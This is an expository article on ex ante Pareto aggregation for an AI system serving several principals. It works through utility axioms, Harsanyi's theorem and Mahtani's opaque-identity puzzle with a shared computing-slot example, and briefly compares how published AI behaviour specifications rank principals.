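# Ex Ante Pareto Aggregation: Combining Several Principals' Preferences Under Risk in One AI System

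## One AI system, several principals, and choices under risk

Ex ante Pareto aggregation is a way of combining several people's preferences into a single ranking of options whose outcomes are uncertain. It comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares social arrangements by how well people fare under them. In artificial intelligence, it applies to systems that act on behalf of more than one person or organisation, called principals. An assistant that books meeting rooms for an office has several principals, and so does one that schedules jobs on a university's computers.

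*Ex ante* means before anyone knows which outcome will occur, and *ex post* means after. The ex ante Pareto condition depends only on what each principal can expect beforehand. If at least one principal prefers option A to option B, and no principal prefers B to A, the AI system must rank A higher. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that if a decision-maker satisfies a condition of this kind, together with some standard assumptions about rational choice, it must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Most of the later argument is about whether to accept the sum or give up one of the assumptions.

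### The computing slot

Suppose an assistant controls one slot of time on a shared computer, and Ana and Ben both want it. The assistant can give the whole slot to either of them, split it equally, or toss a fair coin and give the whole slot to the winner.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give the slot to Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Give the slot to Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Split the slot | 0.4 | 0.4 |
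| Toss a fair coin for the slot | 0.5 (expected) | 0.5 (expected) |

Each of them values half a slot less than half as much as a whole one, perhaps because their jobs spend a long time loading data before they do anything useful. The figures for the coin toss are averages. Ana has a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0, so her figure is 0.5.

Ana and Ben disagree about which of them should get the slot. Both prefer the coin toss to the split, because each does better in expectation with the coin. But the coin toss guarantees that one of them ends up with nothing, while the split gives each of them something, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference.

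### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this literature, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. The coin toss is a lottery with two outcomes, "Ana has the slot" and "Ben has the slot", each with probability one half. A sure outcome, such as the split, is a lottery with a single outcome. A principal's prospects are what a lottery offers that principal, judged before its outcome is known. For simplicity, Ana and Ben care here only about their own computing time, but the theory doesn't require people to be selfish. If Ana minded Ben going without, the same method would apply with different utilities for her.

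The utilities in the table represent preferences over lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that numbers can represent a person's preferences in this way if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

Two of the axioms apply to any ranking, whether or not it involves chance. Ana's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

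Ana prefers the whole slot to half of it, and half to nothing. Suppose she can exchange the half for a gamble that gives her the whole slot with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and keeps her half when *p* is close to 0. The continuity axiom requires some value of *p* in between at which she is indifferent. It excludes a person who considers some outcome so terrible that they would not accept any chance of it, however tiny, for an ordinary gain.

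The fourth and most important axiom, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries survive when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Ana prefers the coin toss to the split. Now suppose the computer has a one-in-four chance of breaking down tonight, in which case nobody gets anything, whatever the assistant decided. If her preferences satisfy independence, she still prefers the coin toss. The breakdown is equally likely and equally bad either way, so it gives her no reason to change her mind. People violate this axiom, in experiments and elsewhere, but it has obvious appeal as a rule for a careful decision-maker.

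### From axioms to numbers

The result that von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained is that anyone who satisfies the four axioms has a utility function *U* with a convenient property. For a lottery *L* that yields outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ,

*U*(*L*) = *p*₁*U*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₖ*U*(*x*ₖ),

and the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its *U* is higher. The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. A function with this property is a vNM utility.

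The proof builds the function from the person's own choices. In the slot example, Ana's best outcome, the whole slot, is assigned 1, and her worst, nothing, is assigned 0. Half a slot is assigned the probability of winning at which she is indifferent between having the half for certain and gambling for the whole. That probability is 0.4, which is the value in the table.

Another lottery gives Ana the whole slot with probability one half and half a slot with probability one half. By independence, she loses nothing if the assistant replaces the half slot with the gamble she finds equally good, a 40 per cent chance of the whole slot. The resulting two-stage gamble gives her the whole slot with total probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The expected-utility formula gives the same 0.7. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of the whole slot, and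 she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

So the number 0.4 reflects which gambles Ana would accept, which already includes her attitude to risk. People often misread it as a measure of how much she enjoys half a slot. If Ana and Ben had each been indifferent at 0.6 instead, both would have preferred the split to the coin toss.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. As Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the theorem, *U* can give way to any function of the form

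*U*′ = *aU* + *b*, with *a* positive,

and to no other, if the expected-utility formula is to keep working. Multiply Ana's numbers by 10 and add 5. The whole slot is now worth 15, half of it 9, nothing 5, and the coin toss 10. She still prefers the coin toss to the split, 10 to 9, and every other choice she would make stays the same. Temperature behaves similarly, since Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and neither is more correct. What does carry over from one scale to another is the ratio of differences. Moving from nothing to half a slot covers 0.4 of the distance from nothing to a whole slot on Ana's old scale, and (9 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.4 on the new one.

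This freedom is harmless for a single person, but not when an AI system adds Ana's utilities to Ben's. In the table's units, the totals are 1 for giving the slot to Ana, 1 for giving it to Ben, 1 for the coin toss and 0.8 for the split. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 doesn't change what he wants, but the totals become 1, 10, 5.5 and 4.4, and giving him the slot now looks far better than any other option. We cannot tell from Ana's and Ben's choices over lotteries which units are right, because the axioms apply to each person separately and don't compare one person's units with another's.

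The coin toss, however, comes out above the split whatever positive factors multiply the two columns. This is the only pair of options in the table whose order never changes, because it is the only pair that Ana and Ben rank the same way.

### Risk and uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed that Ana and Ben accept the same probabilities, which is reasonable for a fair coin. Economists use "risk" for situations like this, where the probabilities are given, and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. This differs from everyday speech, in which a risk is a chance of loss. Mongin and Pivato's examples are roulette for risk and betting on a horse race for uncertainty.

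The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. In it, a person chooses between plans that assign a consequence to each possible state of the world but don't specify how probable each state is. Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from sufficiently orderly preferences over such plans. A person who satisfies his axioms behaves as if she had assigned probabilities to the states and then maximised expected utility. Uncertainty therefore largely reduces to risk for one decision-maker, but not for several, because these probabilities are personal and, as Mongin and Pivato stress, typically vary between individuals.

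Suppose the assistant in the slot example offers a different rule, under which Ana gets the slot if tonight's maintenance work ends before six and Ben gets it otherwise. Ana thinks an early finish is 80 per cent likely, so her expected utility is 0.8. Ben thinks it is 30 per cent likely, so his is 0.7. Both prefer this rule to the coin toss. If they agreed on the probability, their expected utilities would add up to exactly 1, because the rule always gives the whole slot to one of them. Here they add up to 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from their disagreement, and at least one of their forecasts must be wrong.

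Whether an AI system should treat such an agreement as a real improvement is a much harder question than whether it should prefer the coin toss to the split. It is also likely to come up more often, because few of the decisions that people hand to an assistant have odds as clear as a coin toss, and colleagues who disagree about what they want will often also disagree about what is going to happen.

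### From welfare economics to AI

Classical welfare economics dealt little with risk. Its two fundamental theorems relate competitive markets to Pareto optimality, and they assume that buyers and sellers are certain about what they are trading and agree about it. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, on combining individual rankings into a social one, is most naturally read with the same assumption. To account for uncertainty, Gérard Debreu proposed in 1959 to treat an umbrella when it rains and an umbrella when the sun shines as two different goods. But the old theorems then apply only if each of these goods has its own market, and, as Mongin and Pivato observe, this is clearly not the case.

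Harsanyi had already taken a different approach in two papers that applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to social choices. In 1953 he sketched the idea of an impartial observer, someone who judges a society without knowing which position in it will be hers. In a longer paper in 1955, he revisited that argument and added the theorem about weighted sums. According to Mongin and Pivato, economists took some time to see that the two papers had changed the direction of their field.

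In Harsanyi's setting, a social ranking maximises the sum and expresses an ethical judgement about what would be best for everyone, whereas an AI system makes the choice itself. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) study this second case in *Servant of Many Masters*. They imagine two or more principals ("individuals, companies, or states") who are considering building or acquiring an agent together and want to know how much it will favour each of them. Earlier research on aligning AI with human values had mostly concentrated on a single person, or a team whose members hardly disagree, and Critch and Russell regard even that problem as very difficult. They find that Harsanyi's fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals hold different beliefs.

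A company or government that could build its own AI system has reason to join a shared one only if it expects the shared one to serve it better. A shared design that passes up an improvement every party would have welcomed makes building separately more attractive and rival systems more likely.

### How current assistants handle several principals

Today's AI assistants already serve several principals at once, and their developers' published rules handle this mainly by ranking the principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users. These typically receive trust "in roughly the order given above", though the ranking is "not a strict hierarchy". When the wishes of an operator and a user genuinely conflict,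 Claude should lean towards the operator, but not to the point of actively harming users or keeping them from help they urgently need. The constitution also refers to giving weight to different parties, but it leaves the weighing to judgement and bases the weight on role and responsibility rather than on utility functions.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) sorted instructions into five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest were root, system, developer, user and guideline. Higher levels overrode lower ones. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. The ranking remains. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says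 that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

OpenAI also gives a reason for working this way in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or ignore instructions according to its view of the social good, it would end up judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a serious objection to letting an assistant add up utilities whenever it sees fit.

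Authority settles the matter easily if Ana built the scheduling tool and Ben uses it, but it helps much less if both are users. In the October 2025 edition, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level when the two conflict. This makes sense when one person changes her mind, but applied literally to two people in a single conversation, it would give the slot to whoever typed last. Colleagues who share an assistant will often have the same level of authority, so whoever sets it up still has to choose a rule for dividing what they all want.

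## What the ex ante Pareto condition says, and what it does not

In the slot example, Ana and Ben both prefer the coin toss to the split, so the ex ante Pareto condition requires an assistant acting for both to rank the toss higher. It requires nothing else in this example. Economists state the condition in three strengths, and theorems based on it don't all use the same one.

### Three strengths

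Take any two lotteries, *L* and *M*.

- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between *L* and *M*, the system is indifferent too.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal prefers *L* to *M*, the system prefers *L*.
- *Strict Pareto*: if at least one principal prefers *L* to *M*, and no principal prefers *M* to *L*, the system prefers *L*.

The ex ante Pareto condition, without further qualification, is the strict form, which some authors call "strong".

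Weak Pareto is enough to rank the coin toss above the split, because Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the toss and 0.4 from the split. If the coin is loaded so that Ana wins with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.6, Ana is indifferent, since she expects 0.4 either way, while Ben still prefers the toss. Weak Pareto no longer applies, but strict Pareto still ranks the loaded coin above the split. In an office of two hundred people, almost any booking leaves somebody indifferent, and a system that satisfied only weak Pareto could then ignore everyone else's preferences.

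Pareto indifference has surprising consequences. Suppose a lottery gives the slot to Ana with probability 0.4, to Ben with probability 0.4, and to nobody with probability 0.2. Each has an expected utility of 0.4, the same as from the split, so the system must be indifferent between the two. Yet the split gives both of them something for certain, while the lottery leaves the slot unused one time in five. Anyone who objects to this indifference is giving weight to something that neither Ana nor Ben does, such as an even division.

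Strict Pareto implies weak Pareto, but neither implies Pareto indifference. An assistant that ranks options by total utility and breaks ties in favour of the option that sends fewer emails satisfies strict Pareto but violates Pareto indifference. An assistant that follows Ana's preferences alone satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, but violates strict Pareto when she is indifferent between two options and Ben isn't. An assistant that minimises total utility also satisfies Pareto indifference, because that condition doesn't specify the direction in which preferences should count.

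### How little the condition settles

Ana and Ben agree only on how to rank the toss and the split, so the condition doesn't determine the order of the other five pairs. Of the 24 ways to rank four options without ties, the condition excludes the 12 that put the split above the toss. It allows all the others, including some that rank giving the slot to Ana first and some that rank giving it to Ben first.

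Allowing loaded coins doesn't help to choose between Ana and Ben. A coin that Ana wins with probability *p* is worth *p* to her and 1 − *p* to him, so any change in *p* helps one and hurts the other. The condition ranks every coin with *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 above the split, but it doesn't rank any of these coins above another.

A similar example in the philosopher Luc Bovens's *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) shows how much room ex ante Pareto leaves for other values. One option gives Alice a utility of 1 and Belinda 0. The other gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The even division has a lower total, but the principle provides no argument against an egalitarian who prefers it, because Belinda prefers it too.

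### Outcomes, states and policies

The ex post Pareto condition applies the same idea to outcomes. If at least one principal prefers one outcome to another, and nobody has the opposite preference, the system must rank the preferred outcome higher. In the slot example, Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of sure outcomes, and the coin toss isn't a sure outcome, so the ex post condition implies no ranking. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) extends Pareto from outcomes to lotteries with a separate assumption, the principle of Personal Good, and describes the extension as very modest. The paper acknowledges that some egalitarians will still reject the principle because it leaves no room for an independent concern with equality in the final outcome.

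"Ex post" is also used to compare what two options would in fact deliver. Anna Mahtani gives a one-person example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020). A risky option gives Ethan 7 units of welfare if a coin has landed heads and nothing if it has landed tails, while a safe option gives him 4. The safe option is better ex ante, because its expected welfare is 4 and the risky option's is 3.5. But if the coin has landed heads and the decision-maker can't see it, the risky option is better ex post, because it would in fact give Ethan 7.

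A much more demanding condition requires an option to be better in every state, however the uncertainty turns out. The coin toss fails this test against the split, because whichever side comes up, the loser would have done better with half a slot. A coin toss that starts the winner's job promptly passes against one that is identical except that it starts the job an hour late. The winner is better off with the prompt start, and the loser gets nothing either way. Ana and Ben will both prefer the prompt start as long as each sees some chance of winning, even if they disagree about the odds, whereas ordinary ex ante agreement can depend on such a disagreement.

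There are also stages between ex ante and ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, distinguish an objective source of uncertainty, such as a coin toss, from a subjective one, such as when tonight's maintenance will end. People who have learned about one source but not the other have interim preferences, which have their own versions of the Pareto principle. Ana and Ben might agree on a plan in the afternoon but disagree about it after the maintenance has ended and before the coin lands.

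Pareto optimality is a property of a policy, not of a ranking. A policy is Pareto-optimal if every alternative that one principal expects to be better is one that another expects to be worse. Giving the slot to Ana, giving it to Ben, and tossing any coin for it, fair or loaded, are all Pareto-optimal, but the split is not. The condition doesn't imply that every Pareto-optimal option is better than every option that isn't. For example, it doesn't rank giving Ana the slot against the split, because Ben prefers the split.

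A system that satisfies strict Pareto and picks its highest-ranked option always picks a Pareto-optimal one. But a system can pick a Pareto-optimal option and still violate strict Pareto. Suppose Ana and the other principal both prefer the toss to the split, but an assistant ranks "Ana gets the slot" first, the split second and the toss third. It gives the slot to Ana, which is Pareto-optimal, so nobody watching its choices will notice the violation. If the office later forbids it to give anyone the whole slot without a draw, it will choose the split over the toss.

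### Preferring an option and being better off with it

The condition as stated is about what the principals prefer. Many philosophers use a version about what is better for the principals, and the two versions can give different results.

Suppose the assistant can see from past runs that Ana's job will finish in half a slot, although she thinks it needs more. She and Ben both prefer the toss to the split, so the preference version ranks the toss higher. But half a slot would be worth 1 to Ana and the toss only 0.5, so the toss is no longer better for both of them, and the welfare version gives no ranking. Or suppose Ben knows that Ana has a deadline tonight and wants her to have the slot, although his own job would benefit from it. Then they both prefer giving it to her, but doing so isn't better for both of them.

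The versions can also use different probabilities. A principal's preferences reflect her own probabilities, but Mahtani defines a person's prospects as her expected welfare calculated with the decision-maker's probabilities. The legal scholar Matthew Adler gives a reason for not relying on the person's own probabilities in *The Puzzle of Ex Ante Efficiency*. A choice that someone would rationally approve in advance can turn out worse for her, and her approval depends on what she currently believes. Adler argues that what a government morally ought to do depends on its own beliefs or on the objective probabilities, not on her beliefs.

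An assistant that adopted the welfare version could overrule Ana and Ben on a point where they agree whenever it thought it knew better. With the preference version, it would act on their mistakes. In Ana's case, it could easily correct the mistake by telling her how long her job will take and asking her again.

### The winner and the loser

Mahtani first objected in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that a person's prospects depend on how the decision-maker describes that person. If she is right, a condition that compares prospects has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the descriptions.

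The argument starts from a puzzle of the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a light in the evening sky Hesperus and a light in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can rationally believe that Hesperus is over there without believing that Phosphorus is. They can also rationally give the two claims different probabilities, and the same can happen with two names for one person.

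In Mahtani's main example, a doctor called Penelope has one dose of a medicine and two patients on their way, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either of them, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Reception reports that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late, and Penelope thinks each is equally likely to be Alice. If she gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5, which is better than the 4 they would each get from half a dose. But when the same two patients are identified by surname, Ms Smith has an expected welfare of 10 and Ms Jones has 0, so Ms Jones would do better with half a dose.

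The slot example has the same structure. Suppose the assistant has tossed the coin but hasn't looked at it.

| Option | Ana | Ben | The winner | The loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for the slot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Split the slot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

By name, both do better with the toss. Under the other descriptions, the loser does better with the split.

Mahtani anticipates the objection that the last two columns show outcomes and not prospects. If there is a small chance that the medicine won't work, Ms Smith's figure becomes an expectation slightly below 10, but the conflict remains.

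Another reply is that "Ana" and "Ben" are proper descriptions and "the winner" is an artificial one. But the decision-maker can call the winner Frank. Someone who has seen the coin might then tell her about Frank and show her photographs, until she knows more about Frank than about Ana or Ben. Ordinary names also don't always refer to the same person across the possibilities she considers. If she is unsure whether George Orwell is Eric Blair, at least one of those names must refer to different people in different states. Mahtani also argues that choosing the relevant descriptions is a moral choice, and the principle loses its appeal if it depends on one.

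She therefore allows any set of descriptions, provided the decision-maker knows that each person has exactly one description in the set. If there are two or more people and any uncertainty, there will be several such sets.

### Mahtani's repair

One way to complete the principle, which Mahtani calls the subvaluationist reading, is to count an option as better if it is Pareto superior under at least one admissible set of descriptions. This is far too permissive, as the choice between giving Ana the slot and splitting it shows. Suppose someone has tossed an unrelated coin and nobody has seen the result. "The G" is Ana if the coin landed heads and Ben if it landed tails, and "the G*" is the other person. Giving Ana the slot is then worth 0.5 to the G and 0.5 to the G*, while the split is worth 0.4 to each. On this reading, giving Ana the slot is therefore better than the split, although Ben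 gets nothing and has no chance of getting anything. Mahtani shows that in almost all cases the reading favours the option with the higher total, which makes it a form of utilitarianism.

Unlike the ordinary condition, the calculation also needs a common unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities, because the G's figure averages them. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, the G expects 0.5 from giving Ana the slot and 2.2 from the split.

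Mahtani prefers the supervaluationist reading, which requires an option to be Pareto superior under *every* admissible set of descriptions. This avoids the contradiction, but the coin toss no longer ranks above the split, because it is not Pareto superior under the descriptions "the winner" and "the loser".

Her definitions lead to a simple test. For each state *s*, find the person who gains least, or loses most, from having *L* instead of *M*. Some admissible description picks out exactly that person in each state, so *L* can be superior only if

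Σ *p*(*s*) · minᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*L*, *s*) − *u*ᵢ(*M*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state and *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s welfare in it. If the total expected gain is also positive, *L* is superior. For the toss against the split, the smallest gain is −0.4 whichever way the coin falls, so the toss fails.

Some risky options pass. In Mahtani's example, one option gives Harry and Ian either 9 each or 0 each, with equal probability, and the other gives them 4 each. The smallest gain from choosing the risky option is 5 in the first case and −4 in the second, which average 0.5. When everyone gets the same amount in each case, it makes no difference how the decision-maker describes them.

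A single bystander can change this. Suppose Martha faces the same choice between a gamble on 9 or 0 and a safe 4, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble is better for Martha, with an expected 4.5 against 4, and makes no difference to Neil. But the smallest gains in the two states are 0 and −4, which average −2, so the gamble doesn't count as superior. If a choice leaves even one person unaffected, the smallest gain in each state is at most zero. The repaired condition then applies only if nobody loses in any state, which is the demanding test that the coin toss failed earlier. In the office of two hundred people, the condition would hardly ever support taking a risk on anyone's behalf.

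Bovens objects that the repair is too strong. In his version of the medicine case, a full dose is worth 1 and half a dose almost nothing. Both patients prefer tossing a coin for the full dose to dividing it, and few egalitarians would insist on dividing a medicine that then barely works. Yet if we call the patient who will receive the dose Ms Lucky and the other Ms Unlucky, the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than division, and the repaired principle no longer supports it. Bovens concludes that the repair blocks the use of chance as a fair way to allocate things. Strictly speaking, the repair only removes the Pareto argument for the toss, so some other principle would have to justify it.

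In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) accepts that her principle does not apply in some cases where it feels as though it should. She keeps it because she thinks the original principle is incoherent. Whether this limitation is acceptable therefore depends on whether there is another way to avoid the incoherence.

### Two ways to keep the original condition

According to the PhilPeople abstract of *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Johan Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk offer a better solution to the puzzle, one that preserves the principle. They support this solution by pointing to its similarity to a standard solution of a comparable puzzle in quantified epistemic logic, the logic of statements about whom or what someone knows. They also argue that even if the puzzle were unsolved, it would do limited damage to welfare economics and ethics.

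Maria Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic* gives an example with two cards lying face down. The Ace of Hearts wins $10 and the Ace of Spades loses $10. In one sense you know which card wins, since it is the Ace of Hearts, but if you have to point to it, you don't. A common restriction in this kind of logic is that knowing something about "the winner" counts as knowing it about a particular person only if you know who the winner is. Applied to the Pareto condition, such a restriction would exclude "the winner" and "the loser" until the assistant looks at the coin, and the toss would again rank above the split. The difficulty is that whether you know which card wins depends on whether you identify cards by suit or by position, so somebody still has to choose how to identify them.

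The preference version of the condition is a more direct answer. Neither Ana nor Ben knows who has lost, so the loser, whoever it is, currently prefers the toss. "Every principal prefers the toss" is therefore true under all four descriptions in the table. Mahtani's argument is about expected welfare as the decision-maker calculates it, so it has much less force against a condition about preferences the principals already have.

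It doesn't disappear entirely, because people's preferences also depend on how the options are described. Ana may not care whether ticket number seven gets the slot if she doesn't know that the ticket is hers. To find out what she prefers, an assistant has to describe the options in a way that lets her recognise herself in them.

### Roles and accounts

An AI system often identifies its principals by a label, such as the next in the queue, the night operator or the owner of an account, and it may have to estimate what they want from the data stored under that label. Penelope's rule of treating the first arrival is an ordinary queue. The second in line does badly under this rule if a scheduler calculates welfare by queue position, but everyone may benefit if it calculates by name before the order of arrival is known.

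Mahtani (2024), in *Names that contain multitudes*, gives the example of owing some marking to a colleague, Dr Brown, without knowing that Dr Brown is also Nerdslayer, her online chess opponent. She expects Dr Brown to benefit if she finishes the marking tonight, and Nerdslayer to benefit if she keeps playing. She advises policymakers to ask how they are describing the people concerned, and whether another description would change the decision. A software team could follow this advice by repeating a calculation with names in place of roles. If the answer changes, the team should ask the people themselves.

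Treating one person's two accounts as two people doesn't affect unanimity if the system attributes the same preferences to both. If it attributes different preferences to them, as in the case of Dr Brown, it registers a conflict that doesn't exist and misses an improvement. A shared account is more dangerous because the system has one set of preferences for two people. If Ana and Ben both log in as "lab", it may treat an option as a unanimous improvement when one of them would have refused it.

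## What follows when everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities

In the slot example, the ex ante Pareto condition alone allows 12 of the 24 possible rankings. If the assistant's own preferences must also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, only four of these remain, and the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's determines which one the assistant has. This is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the example. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the theorem as the usual technical argument for building AI systems that act on people's aggregated preferences, but rejects that conclusion.

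### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises.

- Each principal's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four vNM axioms.
- The AI system's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- Pareto indifference and strict Pareto both hold.

The first two premises give each principal *i* a vNM utility function *U*ᵢ and the system a vNM utility function *W*. The theorem says that, whichever such functions we pick, there are positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that every lottery *L* satisfies

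*W*(*L*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*L*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*L*) + *b*.

The weights are the same for every lottery, and *b* only moves the zero point of *W*. Calling the options "lotteries" also assumes that the principals and the system all use the same probabilities, because the probabilities are part of each option's description.

Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi thought the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". The Pareto premise is even weaker than it looks. The assistant that breaks ties in total utility by sending fewer emails violates Pareto indifference, but the second premise already excludes it because its preferences violate continuity. It would send any number of extra emails for the smallest gain in total utility.

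The online forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* shows that if a system satisfies the axioms, even weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference, provided there is some pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose Ana and Ben are both indifferent between *L* and *M*, and we mix a small chance of the coin toss into *L* and the same chance of the split into *M*. Because both prefer the coin toss to the split, they prefer the first mixture, so the assistant must prefer it too, however small the chance. But if the assistant preferred *M* to *L*, then by continuity a small enough chance would not reverse that preference. So it doesn't prefer *M* to *L*, and the same argument with *L* and *M* swapped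 shows that it doesn't prefer *L* to *M*.

### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake. Authors after Harsanyi have published various other proofs. With finitely many outcomes, the proof needs only some linear algebra.

Each lottery *L* has a list of the principals' expected utilities, *u*(*L*) = (*U*₁(*L*), …, *U*ₙ(*L*)). If two lotteries have the same list, every principal is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the system is too. *W* therefore depends only on the list.

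A mixture of two lotteries gives *L* with probability *p* and *M* with probability 1 − *p*. Because the principals and the system all maximise expected utility, the principals' list of utilities for the mixture is *p* *u*(*L*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*M*), and the system's utility is *p* *W*(*L*) + (1 − *p*) *W*(*M*). So averaging two lists averages their values of *W* in the same proportion, provided everyone uses the same *p*. A function with this property is affine, meaning it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

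Peitler and Schlag show how to find the weights. They choose as many outcomes as possible whose lists are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1. Some choice of weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and constant *b* makes the formula exactly right for these outcomes. The list of any remaining outcome is such a combination of the chosen outcomes' lists, possibly with negative coefficients. For example, the list for outcome *d* might equal the list for *a* plus the list for *b* minus the list for *c*. Then an even chance of *a* or *b* gives every principal the same expected utility as an even chance of *c* or *d*. By Pareto indifference the system is indifferent between the two, so *W*(*d*) = *W*(*a*) + *W*(*b*) − *W*(*c*), and the formula is right for *d* as well. The formula then holds for every lottery, because both sides average over outcomes in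 the same way.

We must still show that the weights can be positive, which is often immediate. For example, Ana prefers getting the slot to leaving it unused, and Ben is indifferent because he gets nothing either way. Strict Pareto then requires the assistant to prefer giving Ana the slot, so her weight is positive.

If two principals always want the same thing, the linear algebra might give them weights of 3 and −1, but weights of 1 and 1 produce the same *W*. Now suppose no set of all-positive weights yields *W*. The separating hyperplane theorem, which says that a flat surface can be placed between two convex sets that don't overlap, then gives a change from one lottery to another that benefits at least one principal, harms none, and doesn't raise *W*. Strict Pareto rules out such a change, so some set of all-positive weights must yield *W*. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*,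 uses a similar argument to obtain non-negative weights from a slightly weaker condition.

### The slot again

In the units used so far, and leaving out the constant, *W* is *a*₁ if Ana gets the slot, *a*₂ if Ben gets it, 0.5(*a*₁ + *a*₂) for the coin toss and 0.4(*a*₁ + *a*₂) for the split. If Ana's weight is larger, giving her the slot ranks first and the toss second. The split ranks third if Ben's weight is less than two thirds of hers, and last if it is more. Swapping Ana and Ben gives the two rankings for when Ben's weight is larger.

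The split is never the best option. The coin toss is never better than both sure outcomes, and with equal weights it ties with them. People who think the toss is fairer than giving Ana the slot will object, as Peter Diamond did to Harsanyi in 1967.

Suppose the assistant's designers want it to care about equality, so they add a bonus of 0.3 to the total utility of the split. The assistant's utilities are now 1 for giving the slot to either person, 1.1 for the split and 0 for leaving the slot unused. No weighted sum with positive weights gives these numbers. The assistant also ranks the split above the coin toss, 1.1 to 1, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. The forum post warns more generally that an AI system with an extra term for equality may make a choice that everyone it serves would reject. The post argues that equality matters because people dislike risk, and that their utilities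 already take this into account. Someone who values an even division for its own sake will not accept that explanation.

Hänni's proof of the theorem gives a method for finding such conflicts. It treats each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome and takes the part of *W* that is perpendicular to all the principals' vectors and to the constant vector. This part is zero only if *W* is a weighted sum of those vectors. Otherwise, shifting probabilities in its direction raises the expected value of *W* without changing any principal's expected utility. For the assistant with the bonus, one such shift starts from a 25% chance of each of the four outcomes. It raises the chance of the split to 35%, and lowers the chances of Ana and Ben getting the slot to 21% each and the chance that it goes unused to 23%. Ana and Ben each still expect 0.35, but the assistant's expected utility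 rises by 0.03.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the vNM axioms allow us to represent the same preferences by any increasing transformation of a utility function, such as its cube. The vNM version is special only because its expected value represents those preferences. To say that the system maximises total welfare, we need a further argument that vNM utility measures how well people fare.

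### When the weights are unique

Once the scales of *W* and the principals' utilities are fixed, the weights are unique exactly when no principal's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Equivalently, for each principal there must be two lotteries between which that principal has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Ana and Ben meet this condition because each cares whether they get the slot or it goes unused, and neither cares whether the other gets it or it goes unused.

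If a third colleague, Cleo, has exactly Ana's preferences, only the sum of Ana's and Cleo's weights is determined. Opposed interests also leave the individual weights undetermined. If the assistant must give the whole slot to either Ana or Ben, Ben's utility is always 1 minus Ana's, and *W* depends only on the difference between their weights. Weights of 3 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 12 and 10, so an auditor who saw only choices of this kind could not tell whether the assistant gives Ben a third of Ana's weight or five sixths of it.

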